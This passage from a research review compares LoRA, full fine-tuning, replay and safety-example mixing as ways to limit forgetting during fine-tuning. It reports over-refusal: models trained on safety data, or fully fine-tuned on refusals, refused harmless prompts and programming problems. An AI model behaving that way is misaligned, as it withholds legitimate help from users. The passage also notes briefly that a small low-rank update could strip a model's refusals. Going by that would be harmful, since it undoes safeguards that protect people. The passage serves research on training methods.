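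In maths, full fine-tuning had the better trade-off between learning and forgetting. It scored 9 points higher than LoRA with pretraining, at almost the same retention, and less than 2 points higher with instruction tuning. Neither method caused much forgetting on the web pages used for maths pretraining, which consist largely of ordinary English sentences. LoRA's protection against forgetting is probably most useful when the new data differs most from what the model has already learned, as code did here.

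Biderman and colleagues also measured the rank of the weight changes that full fine-tuning makes. In code pretraining, capturing 90% of the variation in a typical weight change took a rank 10 to 100 times higher than the usual LoRA settings, even at the earliest checkpoint. LoRA cannot make such a change, which may be why it learned less. A low-rank solution could still exist, since full fine-tuning is not constrained to find one.

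LoRA does more than mild regularisation. Full fine-tuning with weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, or dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, led to about as much learning and forgetting as plain full fine-tuning. LoRA at rank 256 learned as much and forgot less, but its retention score still fell from 63.1% to 51.7% after 16 passes over the code questions.

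### Does LoRA forget less when it learns as much?

Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, tested whether LoRA forgets less only because it learns less. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a small, older language model, on six classification tasks until LoRA and full fine-tuning reached equivalent accuracy, then measured how well each model still predicted text from its original training data. LoRA forgot less on all six tasks, so its advantage here did not come from learning less.

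*Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) found no such advantage when it used fine-tuning to teach facts to Qwen2.5-1.5B. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, each method corrected 168 answers that the model had got wrong. Full fine-tuning spoiled 188 answers that had been right, and rank-16 LoRA spoiled 176. On a test of medical questions, LoRA corrected two more answers than full fine-tuning and spoiled 22 more.

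*Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (Pandey, 2026) reports a much larger benefit from training BERT, another small, older model, on four tasks in a row. Average forgetting over five runs was 19.9 points with full fine-tuning and 0.6 with LoRA. But the LoRA models also ended with lower average accuracy, 59.5% against 64.5%. Pandey used the same learning rate for both methods, whereas Biderman and colleagues found that LoRA needs one about ten times as high as full fine-tuning. The LoRA models were therefore probably undertrained, and forgot less partly because training changed them less.

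Pandey also froze different shares of the model's weights without LoRA. Forgetting dropped sharply once more than about 95% of the weights were frozen, and training only the final classifier did about as well as LoRA. In these experiments, the protection may have come from freezing nearly all the weights, with low rank contributing little.

### Few directions, any distance

Rank limits how many independent directions a change can use. It puts no limit on how far the weights can move. Let *a* and *b* be lists of numbers of length 1, and consider the correction

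$$\Delta = s\,ab^{\top}, \qquad \operatorname{rank}(\Delta) = 1, \qquad \|\Delta\|_F = s$$

The last expression is the overall size of the change, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The rank is 1 for every positive *s*, so a rank-one change can be any size. Adding 0.01 to each diagonal entry of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix is a full-rank change, but its size is only 0.01 × √4096 = 0.64. A rank-one change with *s* = 100 moves the weights more than 150 times as far.

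A large low-rank change can also leave a distinctive mark on a matrix. Singular value decomposition breaks any matrix into a sum of simple parts:

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Each part responds to one input direction *v<sub>i</sub>*, produces one output direction *u<sub>i</sub>*, and has a strength σ<sub>i</sub>, called its singular value. The strongest parts have the most influence on what the matrix does. Shuttleworth and colleagues compared the strongest parts before and after training. Full fine-tuning adjusted the existing directions slightly. LoRA added strong new ones that resembled none of the originals, and Shuttleworth and colleagues called these intruder dimensions. Formally, a direction *y* in the tuned matrix is an intruder if

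$$\max_i \cos(y, u_i) < \varepsilon$$

for a chosen threshold ε, where the *u<sub>i</sub>* are the directions of the original matrix.

The rank-one example shows how an intruder can arise. If *a* is an equal mixture of all 4,096 original output directions, its cosine similarity to each is 1/√4096, or about 0.016. If *s* is also much larger than the original singular values, the strongest direction in the new matrix will be almost exactly *a*, which is not close to any of the original directions.

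Shuttleworth and colleagues tested whether intruders cause forgetting by weakening them after training. They multiplied the singular value of the strongest intruder in each matrix by a factor between 0 and 1. In a Llama-2-7B model that had learned maths at rank 256, a factor of 0.3 removed a third of the forgetting and lowered maths accuracy by only 0.1%. Weakening original directions of similar strength made the forgetting worse. This is good evidence that intruders contribute to LoRA's forgetting, but they cannot explain forgetting in general, because full fine-tuning also causes it and produced almost no intruders.

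In the same experiments, LoRA's advantage shrank or reversed in some settings. At high learning rates, rank-8 LoRA developed many intruders and forgot more than full fine-tuning. Fixing α at 8 gave about the same task accuracy as α = 2*r* but more forgetting. LoRA also did worse than full fine-tuning when the researchers trained RoBERTa on six tasks in sequence, merging each adapter into the weights before starting the next. Each task added more intruders, and models trained at the lowest ranks forgot the most.

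That last result is the opposite of Pandey's. The low learning rate in Pandey's runs may partly explain the difference, since it would have kept each correction small. Developers who need several skills from one model can also avoid the build-up by keeping a separate adapter for each skill, as Shuttleworth and colleagues recommend.

### A case where LoRA lost on both counts

In *Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare* (2026), Abonizio, Lopes and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on Brazil's 178 official clinical guidelines, which other language models had rewritten as paraphrases, encyclopaedia-style articles, and questions with answers. A single model wrote one version of the data, and four models wrote a larger version. They scored the trained models on open questions about the guidelines and on five outside tests covering medicine, Brazilian university admissions and instruction-following.

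| Training data | Method | Guideline questions correct | Average on outside tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original model | 27.9% | 68.8% |
| From one model | Full | 66.3% | 66.9% |
| | LoRA | 65.2% | 62.8% |
| From four models | Full | 86.3% | 64.1% |
| | LoRA | 77.1% | 61.1% |

The comparison using data from one model is fairer because LoRA and full fine-tuning made nearly equal gains. LoRA lost 6.0 points on the outside tests, while full fine-tuning lost 1.9. With data from four models, LoRA also fell 9 points behind full fine-tuning on the guidelines. The biggest gap in forgetting was in instruction-following, where the first LoRA model dropped 11.1 points and the fully tuned one dropped 3.9.

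Abonizio and colleagues suggest intruder dimensions as the cause, but they did not check the weights for them. They also do not state the adapter's rank or learning rate for this comparison, so a poor choice of either could explain the result. The result still shows that LoRA can lead to more forgetting and less learning, despite its reputation.

Other work supports this. *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?* (2026) found that nine passes over the training data with rank-8 LoRA lowered a reasoning model's scores on two programming tests by more than full fine-tuning did. Two papers mainly about replay, one by Riemer and colleagues and one by Marek and colleagues, also report heavy forgetting with LoRA.

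### Other adapters, and RL in the same test

Some methods related to LoRA restrict the weights in ways that might protect old abilities better. Orthogonal fine-tuning (OFT) multiplies a weight matrix by a rotation instead of adding a correction to it, which changes the directions in the matrix but not their strengths. PiSSA is a form of LoRA that starts training from the matrix's strongest directions.

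*PEFT-Arena* (Huang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared nine such methods with full fine-tuning, using maths and medicine as the new tasks. It measured general ability as the average score on three tests of instruction-following, factual recall and reasoning. It also ran GRPO with some of the same methods, which allows a direct comparison with RL. These are the changes for Qwen2.5-7B, in percentage points.

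| Training | Weights trained | Maths | General ability after maths | Medicine | General ability after medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | All | +15.3 | −12.7 | +7.3 | −12.6 |
| SFT | LoRA, rank 8 | +7.2 | −7.8 | +1.6 | −10.9 |
| SFT | LoRA, rank 32 | +10.1 | −8.8 | +3.1 | −11.5 |
| SFT | OFT | +11.6 | −2.6 | +2.3 | −4.6 |
| GRPO | All | +12.3 | +1.7 | −0.1 | −3.8 |
| GRPO | LoRA, rank 8 | +10.8 | +1.3 | +0.7 | −4.2 |
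| GRPO | OFT | +13.1 | +1.9 | +0.4 | +0.3 |

When models were trained on medicine with SFT, LoRA lost nearly as much general ability as full fine-tuning and gained less than half as much on medicine. OFT did much better. In a smaller Llama model, maths training with LoRA lowered maths performance at every rank tested and reduced general ability by 15 to 17 points.

In maths, switching from SFT to GRPO helped more than switching adapters. The largest maths gain from any adapter with SFT was 12.5 points, from a bigger version of OFT, but general ability fell 10 points. Training all the weights with GRPO raised maths by 12.3 points and general ability slightly. The case for RL is weaker in medicine, because the Qwen model learned almost nothing from GRPO there.

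Huang and colleagues also found a cheap improvement to SFT that follows from the point about distance. After training, they moved the weights part of the way back towards the original model:

$$W(\lambda) = W_0 + \lambda\,(W_{\text{tuned}} - W_0), \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1$$

For OFT, the scaling applies to the rotation instead. A factor of 0.4 raised the maths gain from 11.6 to 12.8 points and turned a 2.6-point loss of general ability into a 0.6-point gain, which is about as good as full GRPO. Several LoRA-type adapters also recovered much of their lost ability at factors of 0.2 to 0.3, with little loss of performance on the new task. SFT had made the updates too large. The best factor varies with the task and the size of the update, so a developer has to test several values and measure general ability to choose between them.

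The ranking of adapters is less certain, because Huang and colleagues used one learning rate for all the SFT runs and trained each configuration only once. In *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?*, Li, Lu and Liu (2026) criticise both choices. They tuned the learning rate separately for LoRA, OFT, PiSSA and three other adapters, and ran each chosen setting with three random seeds. They measured forgetting by the rise in a model's prediction error on encyclopaedia text.

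With this tuning, LoRA forgot the least in four of six maths comparisons and both coding comparisons, while its task scores stayed competitive. When Llama-3.1-8B learned to code, prediction error rose by 0.011 with LoRA, 0.025 with OFT and 0.043 with PiSSA. LoRA did worst in one case, a small adapter on a Qwen model for which tuning had picked a high learning rate. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026), which ran more than 3,000 experiments, similarly found that, for task performance, the learning rate mattered more than any other setting and well-tuned plain LoRA matched or beat most of its variants.

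OFT's lead in *PEFT-Arena* may therefore be due in large part to a learning rate that happened to suit it. But prediction error on encyclopaedia text may not capture the loss of instruction-following, one of the abilities Huang and colleagues tested. Li and colleagues also left out full fine-tuning, so their results show that LoRA is a good choice among adapters but provide little evidence of how it compares with training all the weights.

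Li and colleagues also found that repairing a model after training can remove some of what it learned. For all six adapters, resetting the strongest directions in each tuned matrix to their original values reduced forgetting more than resetting weaker ones did. Resetting the strongest directions lowered maths accuracy by about 1 point in the Qwen model trained with LoRA but by 27 points in the Llama model, so the changes that caused forgetting in the Llama model were also responsible for much of what it had learned.

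### Training safety in without losing reasoning

Most of this evidence concerns ability rather than safety. LoRA's clearest success with safety is on a different problem, adding refusals to a model without weakening its reasoning. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, often comply with harmful requests. Full fine-tuning on refusals makes them safer but can badly damage their reasoning.

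In *LoRA Is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) fine-tuned two reasoning models, with 7 and 14 billion weights, on harmful requests paired with refusals. They tested the models' safety on 310 other harmful requests, and their reasoning on maths, science and programming problems. Rank-4 LoRA, applied only to the feedforward matrices, made the models about as safe as full fine-tuning did and preserved most of their reasoning ability. The best LoRA versions of the smaller model matched the original on three of four reasoning tests but scored about 3 points lower on safety than full fine-tuning. The larger model lost a little reasoning ability but matched full fine-tuning on safety.

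Their explanation is that refusing depends on only a few directions in the model, so a low-rank correction is enough, while full fine-tuning also makes many changes the task doesn't need. The results at different ranks fit this explanation. Ranks 1 to 8 gave similar reasoning scores, and rank 64 was worse for both reasoning and safety.

Two details weaken the comparison. Xue and Mirzasoleiman used the same learning rate for both methods, which may have been too high for full fine-tuning. They also report that the fully fine-tuned model often refused to answer programming problems. Some of its measured loss in reasoning was therefore over-refusal, which adding a few harmless questions with ordinary answers to the training set might have prevented.

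LoRA doesn't direct its update away from the weights that reasoning depends on. Xue and Mirzasoleiman measured slightly less overlap between the update and the original weights with LoRA than with full fine-tuning, but reducing the overlap further didn't consistently help. Controlling the update's direction requires an additional method, such as Safe LoRA.

The finding also points to a risk for a company that trains a safe model on tool calls. If a rank-4 correction can teach a model to refuse, another rank-4 correction could make it stop refusing. LoRA's low rank offers little protection against this loss. Xue and Mirzasoleiman note that earlier studies found weaker refusals after instruction tuning, whether it used LoRA or full fine-tuning.

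## The case for replaying earlier data

LoRA limits the form of a weight change, but not its effect on the model's answers. Advocates of replay argue that a model forgets because its training objective leaves out everything it is supposed to keep, and that replaying earlier data puts some of it back. When the company fine-tunes its assistant on tool calls, for example, the SFT loss measures only how well the assistant reproduces those calls. If an update also ruins the assistant's summaries of customer complaints, the loss stays the same, so nothing in training opposes the update.

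### Two replay losses

Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, write the combined objective as

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda L_{\text{replay}}$$

where λ sets the weight of the old behaviour against the new task. The replay loss can take two forms. The simpler one trains the model to predict the replayed text, token by token:

$$L_{\text{replay}}^{\text{next-token}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim R} \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

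*R* is the collection of replayed text. The other form compares the model's predictions on that text with those of a frozen copy of the original model, π<sub>0</sub>:

$$L_{\text{replay}}^{\text{KL}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim R} \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_0(\cdot \mid x_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x_{<t})\big)$$

The next-token loss falls when the model predicts the text better, while the KL loss is lowest when the model's predictions are identical to its earlier ones, even where those were wrong.

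If the original model generated the replayed text, the next-token loss equals, on average, KL(π<sub>0</sub> ‖ π<sub>θ</sub>) plus the entropy of π<sub>0</sub>. Training doesn't change that entropy, so lowering the next-token loss lowers the KL divergence by the same amount. SFT minimises a forward KL divergence for the same reason.

Individual training steps still differ, because the next-token loss is noisier. Suppose that at some point in the text the original model gives each of two function names a probability of 0.5, and that fine-tuning has not yet changed this. The KL loss is then at its minimum and exerts no pull. The next-token loss depends on whichever name happened to appear in the sampled text, and it pushes that name's score up by 0.5 and the other's down by 0.5 (before multiplying by the learning rate). Over many samples these pushes cancel out, but each one disturbs the model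 for no benefit. Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026), in *InstructReplay*, derive the expected squared size of this push at the start of training:

$$1 - \sum_v \pi_0(v)^2$$

The sum runs over all possible next tokens *v*. The result is 0.5 in the example and approaches 1 when the model spreads its probability over many tokens.

If another model or a person wrote the text, the two losses no longer match even on average. The next-token loss trains the model to predict unfamiliar writing, while the KL loss still only keeps the model's predictions close to its old ones.

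### Text that the model writes itself

Few companies publish their models' pretraining data, so most people who fine-tune an open model can't replay it. A language model can write a substitute, because it learned to produce similar text during pretraining. Marek and colleagues had a frozen copy of the model write the replay text, given only a marker that opens a document.

Researchers first trained a tiny model with 2 million weights to add numbers, then to reverse digits, sort them, and add modulo 1,000. Without replay, the model's accuracy on each earlier task collapsed, but replaying examples it had generated itself prevented any forgetting.

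In a more realistic test, Marek and colleagues pretrained a model with 205 million weights on 30 billion tokens of general web text, then fine-tuned it on 10 million tokens of maths. Plain full fine-tuning taught the model the maths but made it much worse at predicting the web text. LoRA learned less and forgot more. The KL loss gave the least forgetting, and self-generated text worked as well as real pretraining data. The next-token loss did only slightly worse.

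Abonizio and colleagues saw the same pattern with LoRA. Marek and colleagues used the same small learning rate for every method. LoRA usually needs a higher one, which may explain why it learned less, but the low rate seems less likely to explain the extra forgetting.

The choice of loss mattered more when Marek and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small chat model, on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. Given only the opening marker, the model still wrote text that resembled pretraining data, such as a clinical trial title, an essay on Cinderella and Python code. They compared replaying this text with replaying a public substitute, the pretraining data of another model, OLMo 3. With the KL loss, replaying either one removed almost all the forgetting. With the next-token loss, replaying the substitute caused more forgetting than no replay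 at all, probably because the model was learning two unfamiliar kinds of text.

The Verilog experiment tested forgetting only with multiple-choice questions on science, common sense and general knowledge. These don't show whether the model could still hold a conversation or follow detailed instructions, and later work suggests that this kind of replay protects those abilities less well.

### When the model is full

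Replay can't make room for new knowledge in a model that has no spare capacity. Earlier research estimated that language models can store roughly 2 to 4 bits per weight. Marek and colleagues argue that a small model trained for long enough approaches this limit and must then overwrite old information to store anything new.

They tested this with models of 6 million weights, pretrained mainly on English and then fine-tuned on Spanish with a KL loss on self-generated text. A model pretrained on 20 tokens per weight improved at Spanish without getting worse at English, but one pretrained on 17,000 tokens per weight got worse at English with every improvement in Spanish. When they raised λ to protect the English, the most heavily trained models never reached the target for Spanish, even after 100 passes through the data.

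This could matter in practice because some developers train small models on up to 60,000 tokens per weight to make them cheap to run. But Marek and colleagues judged spare capacity from model size and pretraining loss, without measuring stored information directly. Most of their models were thousands of times smaller than those in commercial use. The Llama model in the Verilog test had spare capacity for its new task.

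Where there is room for it, replay can also save time. Low learning rates reduce forgetting, but below a certain point, halving the rate doubles the number of steps needed to reach the same result. In the Spanish experiments, replay let the researchers use a high learning rate and finish much sooner, while avoiding most of the forgetting that rate would have caused.

### Replay with a LoRA adapter

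Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025), in *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested replay on larger chat models. They trained rank-32 LoRA adapters for four Qwen 2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion weights, on five writing tasks such as simplifying a text or writing a headline for an article. Each task had only 1,000 training examples. They measured gain by how closely the answers resembled reference answers, scored from 0 to 100. They measured forgetting by the average drop on the six general benchmarks Shenfeld and colleagues had used.

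Plain LoRA training raised the models' scores on the new tasks by only 2.5 points and lowered their general benchmark scores by 15.4. After training, the 14-billion-weight model had a lower general score than the untouched 1.5-billion-weight model.

Riemer and colleagues tried two remedies, separately and together. They mixed passages from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, into the training data, using the next-token loss on those passages. They also added a KL penalty, with weight β, for drifting from the original model on the new task's examples. The results are averages over the four models.

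| Web passages per new example (ρ) | KL weight β | Gain | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 15.4 |
| 0 | 0.001 | 2.7 | 8.4 |
| 0 | 0.01 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| 1 | 0 | 2.4 | 5.4 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 1.5 | −0.1 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 2.7 | 2.0 |

A strong KL penalty prevents forgetting mainly by keeping the model from learning, so the useful settings are those that keep the full gain. Replaying one web passage per example cut forgetting by about two thirds, and adding a weak KL penalty reduced it to 2.8 points. Three passages per example reduced it to 2.0 points, and seven did no better.

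Training with a replay rate of ρ takes (1 + ρ) times as much compute, so replaying one passage per example doubles the compute and replaying three quadruples it. The KL penalty also requires predictions from the original model, but LoRA already keeps the original weights frozen in memory, so training doesn't need a second copy.

Riemer and colleagues credit RL's good retention partly to KL penalties like theirs, although Shenfeld and colleagues used none in their RL runs. The results from Riemer and colleagues are good evidence for a different claim, that much of the forgetting in SFT comes from leaving out a penalty that many RL recipes include as standard.

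Some of these findings conflict with other work on replay. Next-token training on substitute text helped in Riemer and colleagues' study but hurt in the Verilog test. The benchmarks may explain the difference, since their average includes following instructions and writing code, and a model trained to write headlines can lose far more on those than on a quiz. They also tried replaying text the model had generated, but couldn't make it varied enough to help much.

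Studies also disagree about the effect of model size. In Riemer and colleagues' plain LoRA runs, forgetting rose from 9.3 points in the smallest model to 20.9 in the largest, whereas Marek and colleagues found that larger models forget less. Riemer and colleagues chose their learning rate on the 3-billion-weight model and used it for every size, so it may have been too high for the larger models.

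### How little is enough

Doubling the cost of training may be unnecessary. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, found that making 1% of the training mix pretraining data was enough to prevent most forgetting, with almost no effect on the new task. They trained models with 41 million to 1.27 billion weights on 12 kinds of text, from emails to legal documents, and varied the amount of new data and the share of replay. From these runs they fitted a formula for the model's prediction loss on pretraining data after fine-tuning:

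$$L_{\text{pt}} = L_{\text{pt}}^0 + A\,\frac{D^{\beta}}{\big((1 + Bp)N\big)^{\alpha}} + E$$

*L*<sup>0</sup><sub>pt</sub> is the loss before fine-tuning, *D* the number of new tokens available, *N* the number of weights and *p* the share of replay. The other letters are constants fitted to each kind of text. β is unrelated to the KL weight. More new data means more forgetting, because the model trains for longer before it stops improving. A larger model forgets less, and replay has the same effect as multiplying the model's size by 1 + *Bp*.

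A small amount of replay has a large effect because *B* is large. With the fitted constants, 1% replay divides the middle term by about 2 for Wikipedia articles, 5 for code and 28 for maths problems. Replay helps most when the new text differs most from the pretraining data. In one run, the replayed text came to only about 600,000 tokens. But with a small pool and long fine-tuning, the model saw the same replayed passages so often that it overfitted to them as well.

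Bethune and colleagues found that only 1% was enough, while Riemer and colleagues devoted half their examples to web text and still lost 5.4 points. However, the two groups measured different things. Bethune and colleagues replayed pretraining text and checked how well the model predicted more text of the same kind. Riemer and colleagues tested chat models on abilities that depend heavily on later instruction tuning, and ordinary web pages may not refresh those abilities.

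Small amounts of replay can also work for later training. In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026), a reasoning adapter trained on repeated solutions lost an extra 13.1 points when training continued on something else. Drawing 6.25% of each batch from the model's earlier training texts cut that extra loss to 1.1 points, within the margin of error. The experiment covered only a mild form of further training.

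The best share varies with the model and the data, and finding it normally takes several runs. Thede, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Replay on Demand*, let the model's losses decide. Their method gives each candidate passage a score,

$$\text{score}(x) = \ell_{\text{now}}(x) - \ell_{\text{ref}}(x)$$

where ℓ is the prediction loss per token. For old text, the reference is the original model, so the score shows how much the model has forgotten. For new text, the reference is a model already trained on the new material, so the score shows how much is left to learn. Each batch takes the passages with the highest scores, whatever their source. All the old passages score zero at first, so training begins with almost no replay. The share rose to between 19% and 32% by the end.

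In one test, a Nemotron model with 12 billion weights was trained on legal text. At the same level of learning, its scores on general tasks fell by 4.9 points with the method and by 6.7 points with a fixed replay share of 10%. A well-chosen fixed share can do about as well. When a Qwen model with 35 billion weights was trained on German text, a fixed share of 32% led to slightly less forgetting on general tasks than the method did, but slightly more as measured by prediction loss. The method spares developers the search for that share, but they have to train a reference model and score twice as many passages as the model trains on.

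Lu, He and colleagues (2026) tried another schedule in *MSSR*, replaying individual examples at growing intervals, as in spaced revision for an exam. The benefit was modest. After three tasks in sequence, a Qwen model averaged 54.5% with this schedule, 52.8% with fixed replay and 52.1% without replay.

### Help with the new task

Replay can help a model learn a new task, even though it takes up training steps that could go to that task. In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, Kotha and Liang (2026) pretrained models with 150 million weights on web text and fine-tuned them on 4 million tokens of maths, code or instructions. The right amount of replay improved the models' predictions on new examples from the target domain. In the best case, fine-tuning without replay would have needed 1.87 times as much target data to match the result.

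The effect also appeared in models with 8 billion weights. When Kotha and Liang trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to navigate websites, it reached 32.9% accuracy without replay, and mixing in general instruction data improved this by up to 4.5%. General instruction data helped more than demonstrations from a different web-navigation task. Replaying general web text while training a Llama model on Basque improved its accuracy on Basque questions by up to 2%.

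Kotha and Liang suggest that fine-tuning is briefly unstable when the data changes, and that a model overfits when it sees few examples. Replay eases both problems. Bethune and colleagues saw a similar effect when new data was scarce. The effect was strongest for text that was rare in pretraining, and it disappeared when Kotha and Liang moved three quarters of the target data into pretraining. A company's private tool calls are very rare in pretraining data, so replay might well improve the assistant's calls as well as protect its other abilities.

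### Replaying conversations instead of web pages

A chat model learns from raw text in pretraining, then from instructions paired with answers. Replaying one kind of data may not protect what it learned from the other. Shi and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning three chat models of about 4 billion weights each on new facts from biomedical articles and engineering documents. They measured forgetting with tests of instruction-following, maths, reasoning, code and general knowledge.

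Plain fine-tuning barely changed the general-knowledge score, which was based on the probabilities the models assigned to fixed answer options. Scores on the four tests that required a written answer fell by 35 points on average. The training answers were short, and the models had begun to answer everything briefly. The median response to an instruction-following question shrank from 190 words to 20. When asked for a letter in lower case urging a friend to vote, one model wrote a single sentence that contained a capital letter.

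Shi and colleagues then kept the fine-tuning the same and changed what they replayed. The results, in percentage points, are averages over the three models and two subjects.

| What the model replays | Replay loss | Gain | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 15.2 | 28.1 |
| The new task's own answers | KL | 14.0 | 20.6 |
| Its own text, written from an opening marker | KL | 15.6 | 9.2 |
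| General instructions with answers from a public data set | Next-token | 15.7 | 7.5 |
| General instructions with its own answers | Next-token | 15.0 | 3.1 |
| General instructions with its own answers | KL | 15.5 | 2.4 |

The gain hardly varied, so this is a fair comparison of forgetting. Replaying text generated with Marek and colleagues' method removed about two thirds of the forgetting, and replaying the model's own answers to instructions removed nearly all of it. When the model had written the answers, the choice of loss made little difference, as the mathematics would suggest. LoRA without replay gained only 5.1 points and still lost 13.7 to forgetting.

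A drop of 2.4 points is in the range that Chen and colleagues reported for RL. However, they used different tasks and tests, and Shi and colleagues did not run RL. Replay has a clear advantage in Shi and colleagues' setting because RL can't reward a fact that the model never produces, whereas SFT can teach the fact while replay protects the model's other abilities. But the replay prompts covered the same general kinds of ability as the tests, and Shi and colleagues did not check whether the models still refused harmful requests.

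The prompts can come from the model too. Ding and Wang (2025), in *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting*, gave Llama-3-70B-Instruct only the marker that opens a user's turn, and the model continued with a plausible user request. They collected 100,000 such requests, had three models answer each one, and kept the answer that the same three models rated highest. They then fine-tuned the Llama model on a mix of 17% medical questions and 83% replay. Its average on four general tests was 39.2%, compared with 39.0% before training. When they replaced the generated replay data with each of eight public instruction sets, the average ranged from 35.9% to 38.8%. They didn't test training on the medical data alone, so the results show which replay data works better but don't measure how much forgetting replay prevented.

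*Jupiter-N Technical Report* (Drayson, 2026) describes a full recipe. Drayson adapted Nemotron 3 Super, an open NVIDIA model with 120 billion weights, to speak Welsh, follow British social norms and work better in a terminal. NVIDIA had published the model's training data, so Drayson could replay original examples alongside newly generated ones.

| Part of the training mix | Examples | Tokens (millions) |
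|---|---|---|
| Terminal sessions | 30,000 | 595.9 |
| Welsh–English texts from parliament and legislation | 37,500 | 9.8 |
| Conversations translated into Welsh | 20,000 | 35.9 |
| British culture and the model's identity | 3,410 | 1.6 |
| Replay: original instruction data | 15,000 | 52.0 |
| Replay: the model's own answers to chat prompts | 8,200 | 13.3 |
| Replay: the model's own reasoning | 2,060 | 3.3 |

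Replay makes up 22% of the examples. Drayson shuffled all the examples together and trained a rank-16 LoRA adapter for one pass, which took just over nine hours on eight GPUs. Scores rose from 43.6% to 52.7% on a terminal benchmark and from 54% to 72% on a small Welsh science quiz. The school maths score stayed level, at 94.0% against 93.6%. The share of harmful tasks the model carried out fell slightly, from 78.6% to 73.4% with reasoning switched off.

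Drayson did not train the large model without replay, so part of this retention may be due to the adapter or the low learning rate. Trial runs on a related model with 4 billion weights give some idea of what replay contributed, although other settings changed between runs. Without the self-generated chat examples, instruction-following fell from 88.7% to 86.1% and maths from 85.8% to 81.7%. With them, instruction-following recovered to 88.2%, but maths was still only 81.1%. The replayed prompts came from conversations and instructions, with no set devoted to maths.

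## The case for mixing in safety examples

Shi and colleagues preserved most of a chat model's abilities by replaying general instructions, but they did not check whether it still refused harmful requests. Advocates of safety-data mixing argue that a developer who wants to preserve refusals should include examples of them in the fine-tuning data. The method is a form of replay limited to one behaviour, and it may need only a few hundred extra examples and no change to the training code.

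### About one refusal per batch

A safety example pairs a harmful request with a safe answer, usually a refusal. In one example from *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023), the user asks for a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house. The answer is an apology, a refusal to help with anything illegal and an offer to help with something else.

The developer shuffles the safety examples into the task data and trains on everything with the ordinary SFT loss. As in replay, the loss then includes both the old behaviour and the new task, and the share of safety examples sets the balance between them.

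Suppose the company adds 300 safety examples to 10,000 tool-call examples. Safety examples then make up 2.9% of the mix, so a batch of 32 contains 0.93 of them on average, and about 39% of batches contain none.

The refusals make up 2.9% of the examples but can have a larger influence on training, because many training programs average the loss over tokens. If a tool call takes 15 tokens and a refusal takes 60, the refusals supply 18,000 of the 168,000 answer tokens, or about 11%.

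A few safety examples can help a lot because their effect grows as the model becomes less likely to refuse. The SFT loss pushes a token's score up in proportion to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives that token. While the model still opens its refusal with "Sorry" 99% of the time, the push is only 0.01. If training on tool calls lowers that probability to 30%, the push rises to 0.7.

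### How many examples it takes

Bianchi and colleagues provided the standard evidence for this method. They trained LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion weights, and a Falcon model with 7 billion, on 20,000 Alpaca instructions plus 100 to 2,000 safety examples. For the safety examples, they took questions that people had written to provoke an AI system, rephrased them as instructions, and had GPT-3.5 Turbo write safe answers.

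Without safety examples, the smaller LLaMA model gave unsafe answers to 44 of 50 malicious instructions. Adding 100 examples reduced harmfulness, and Bianchi and colleagues concluded that 500 to 1,000 were enough for a substantial reduction. With 500, the model's answers to malicious instructions averaged 1.22 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 4. Even 2,000 examples barely changed its scores on three ability tests. On one of these, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, it scored 77.1%, compared with 77.2% without safety examples.

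The safety examples also caused over-refusal. With 2,000 of them, the model responded too cautiously to more than half of 50 harmless prompts that sounded dangerous, such as questions about killing weeds.

These models had received no safety training before the experiment, so the results show that a few hundred examples can teach refusals, but not whether they can protect refusals a model already has.

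In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) used a similar set-up with Llama 2 7B to test whether some safety examples work better than others. They sorted the examples in Bianchi and colleagues' published set into four types, by whether the request was harmful and whether the answer refused it. Some examples paired a harmless request with a refusal. In one, the instruction asked for research into Kentucky's laws on store robberies, and the answer treated it as a plan to commit a robbery.

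When Pham and colleagues added 50 examples of one type at a time, refusals of harmful requests reduced harmfulness the most. Their behaviour-aware sampling therefore selects only these refusals and spreads them evenly across categories of harm. The table compares this method with random selection on the 0-to-4 harmfulness scale and on a separate test with disguised attacks.

| Safety examples added to 20,000 | Harmfulness, random | Harmfulness, behaviour-aware | Attack success, random | Attack success, behaviour-aware |
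|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.37 | – | about 58% | – |
| 50 | 2.16 | 2.07 | 50.7% | 46.9% |
| 150 | 1.48 | 1.19 | 27.4% | 20.4% |
| 250 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 14.4% | 11.9% |
| 500 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 8.7% | 7.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 7.1% | 6.3% |

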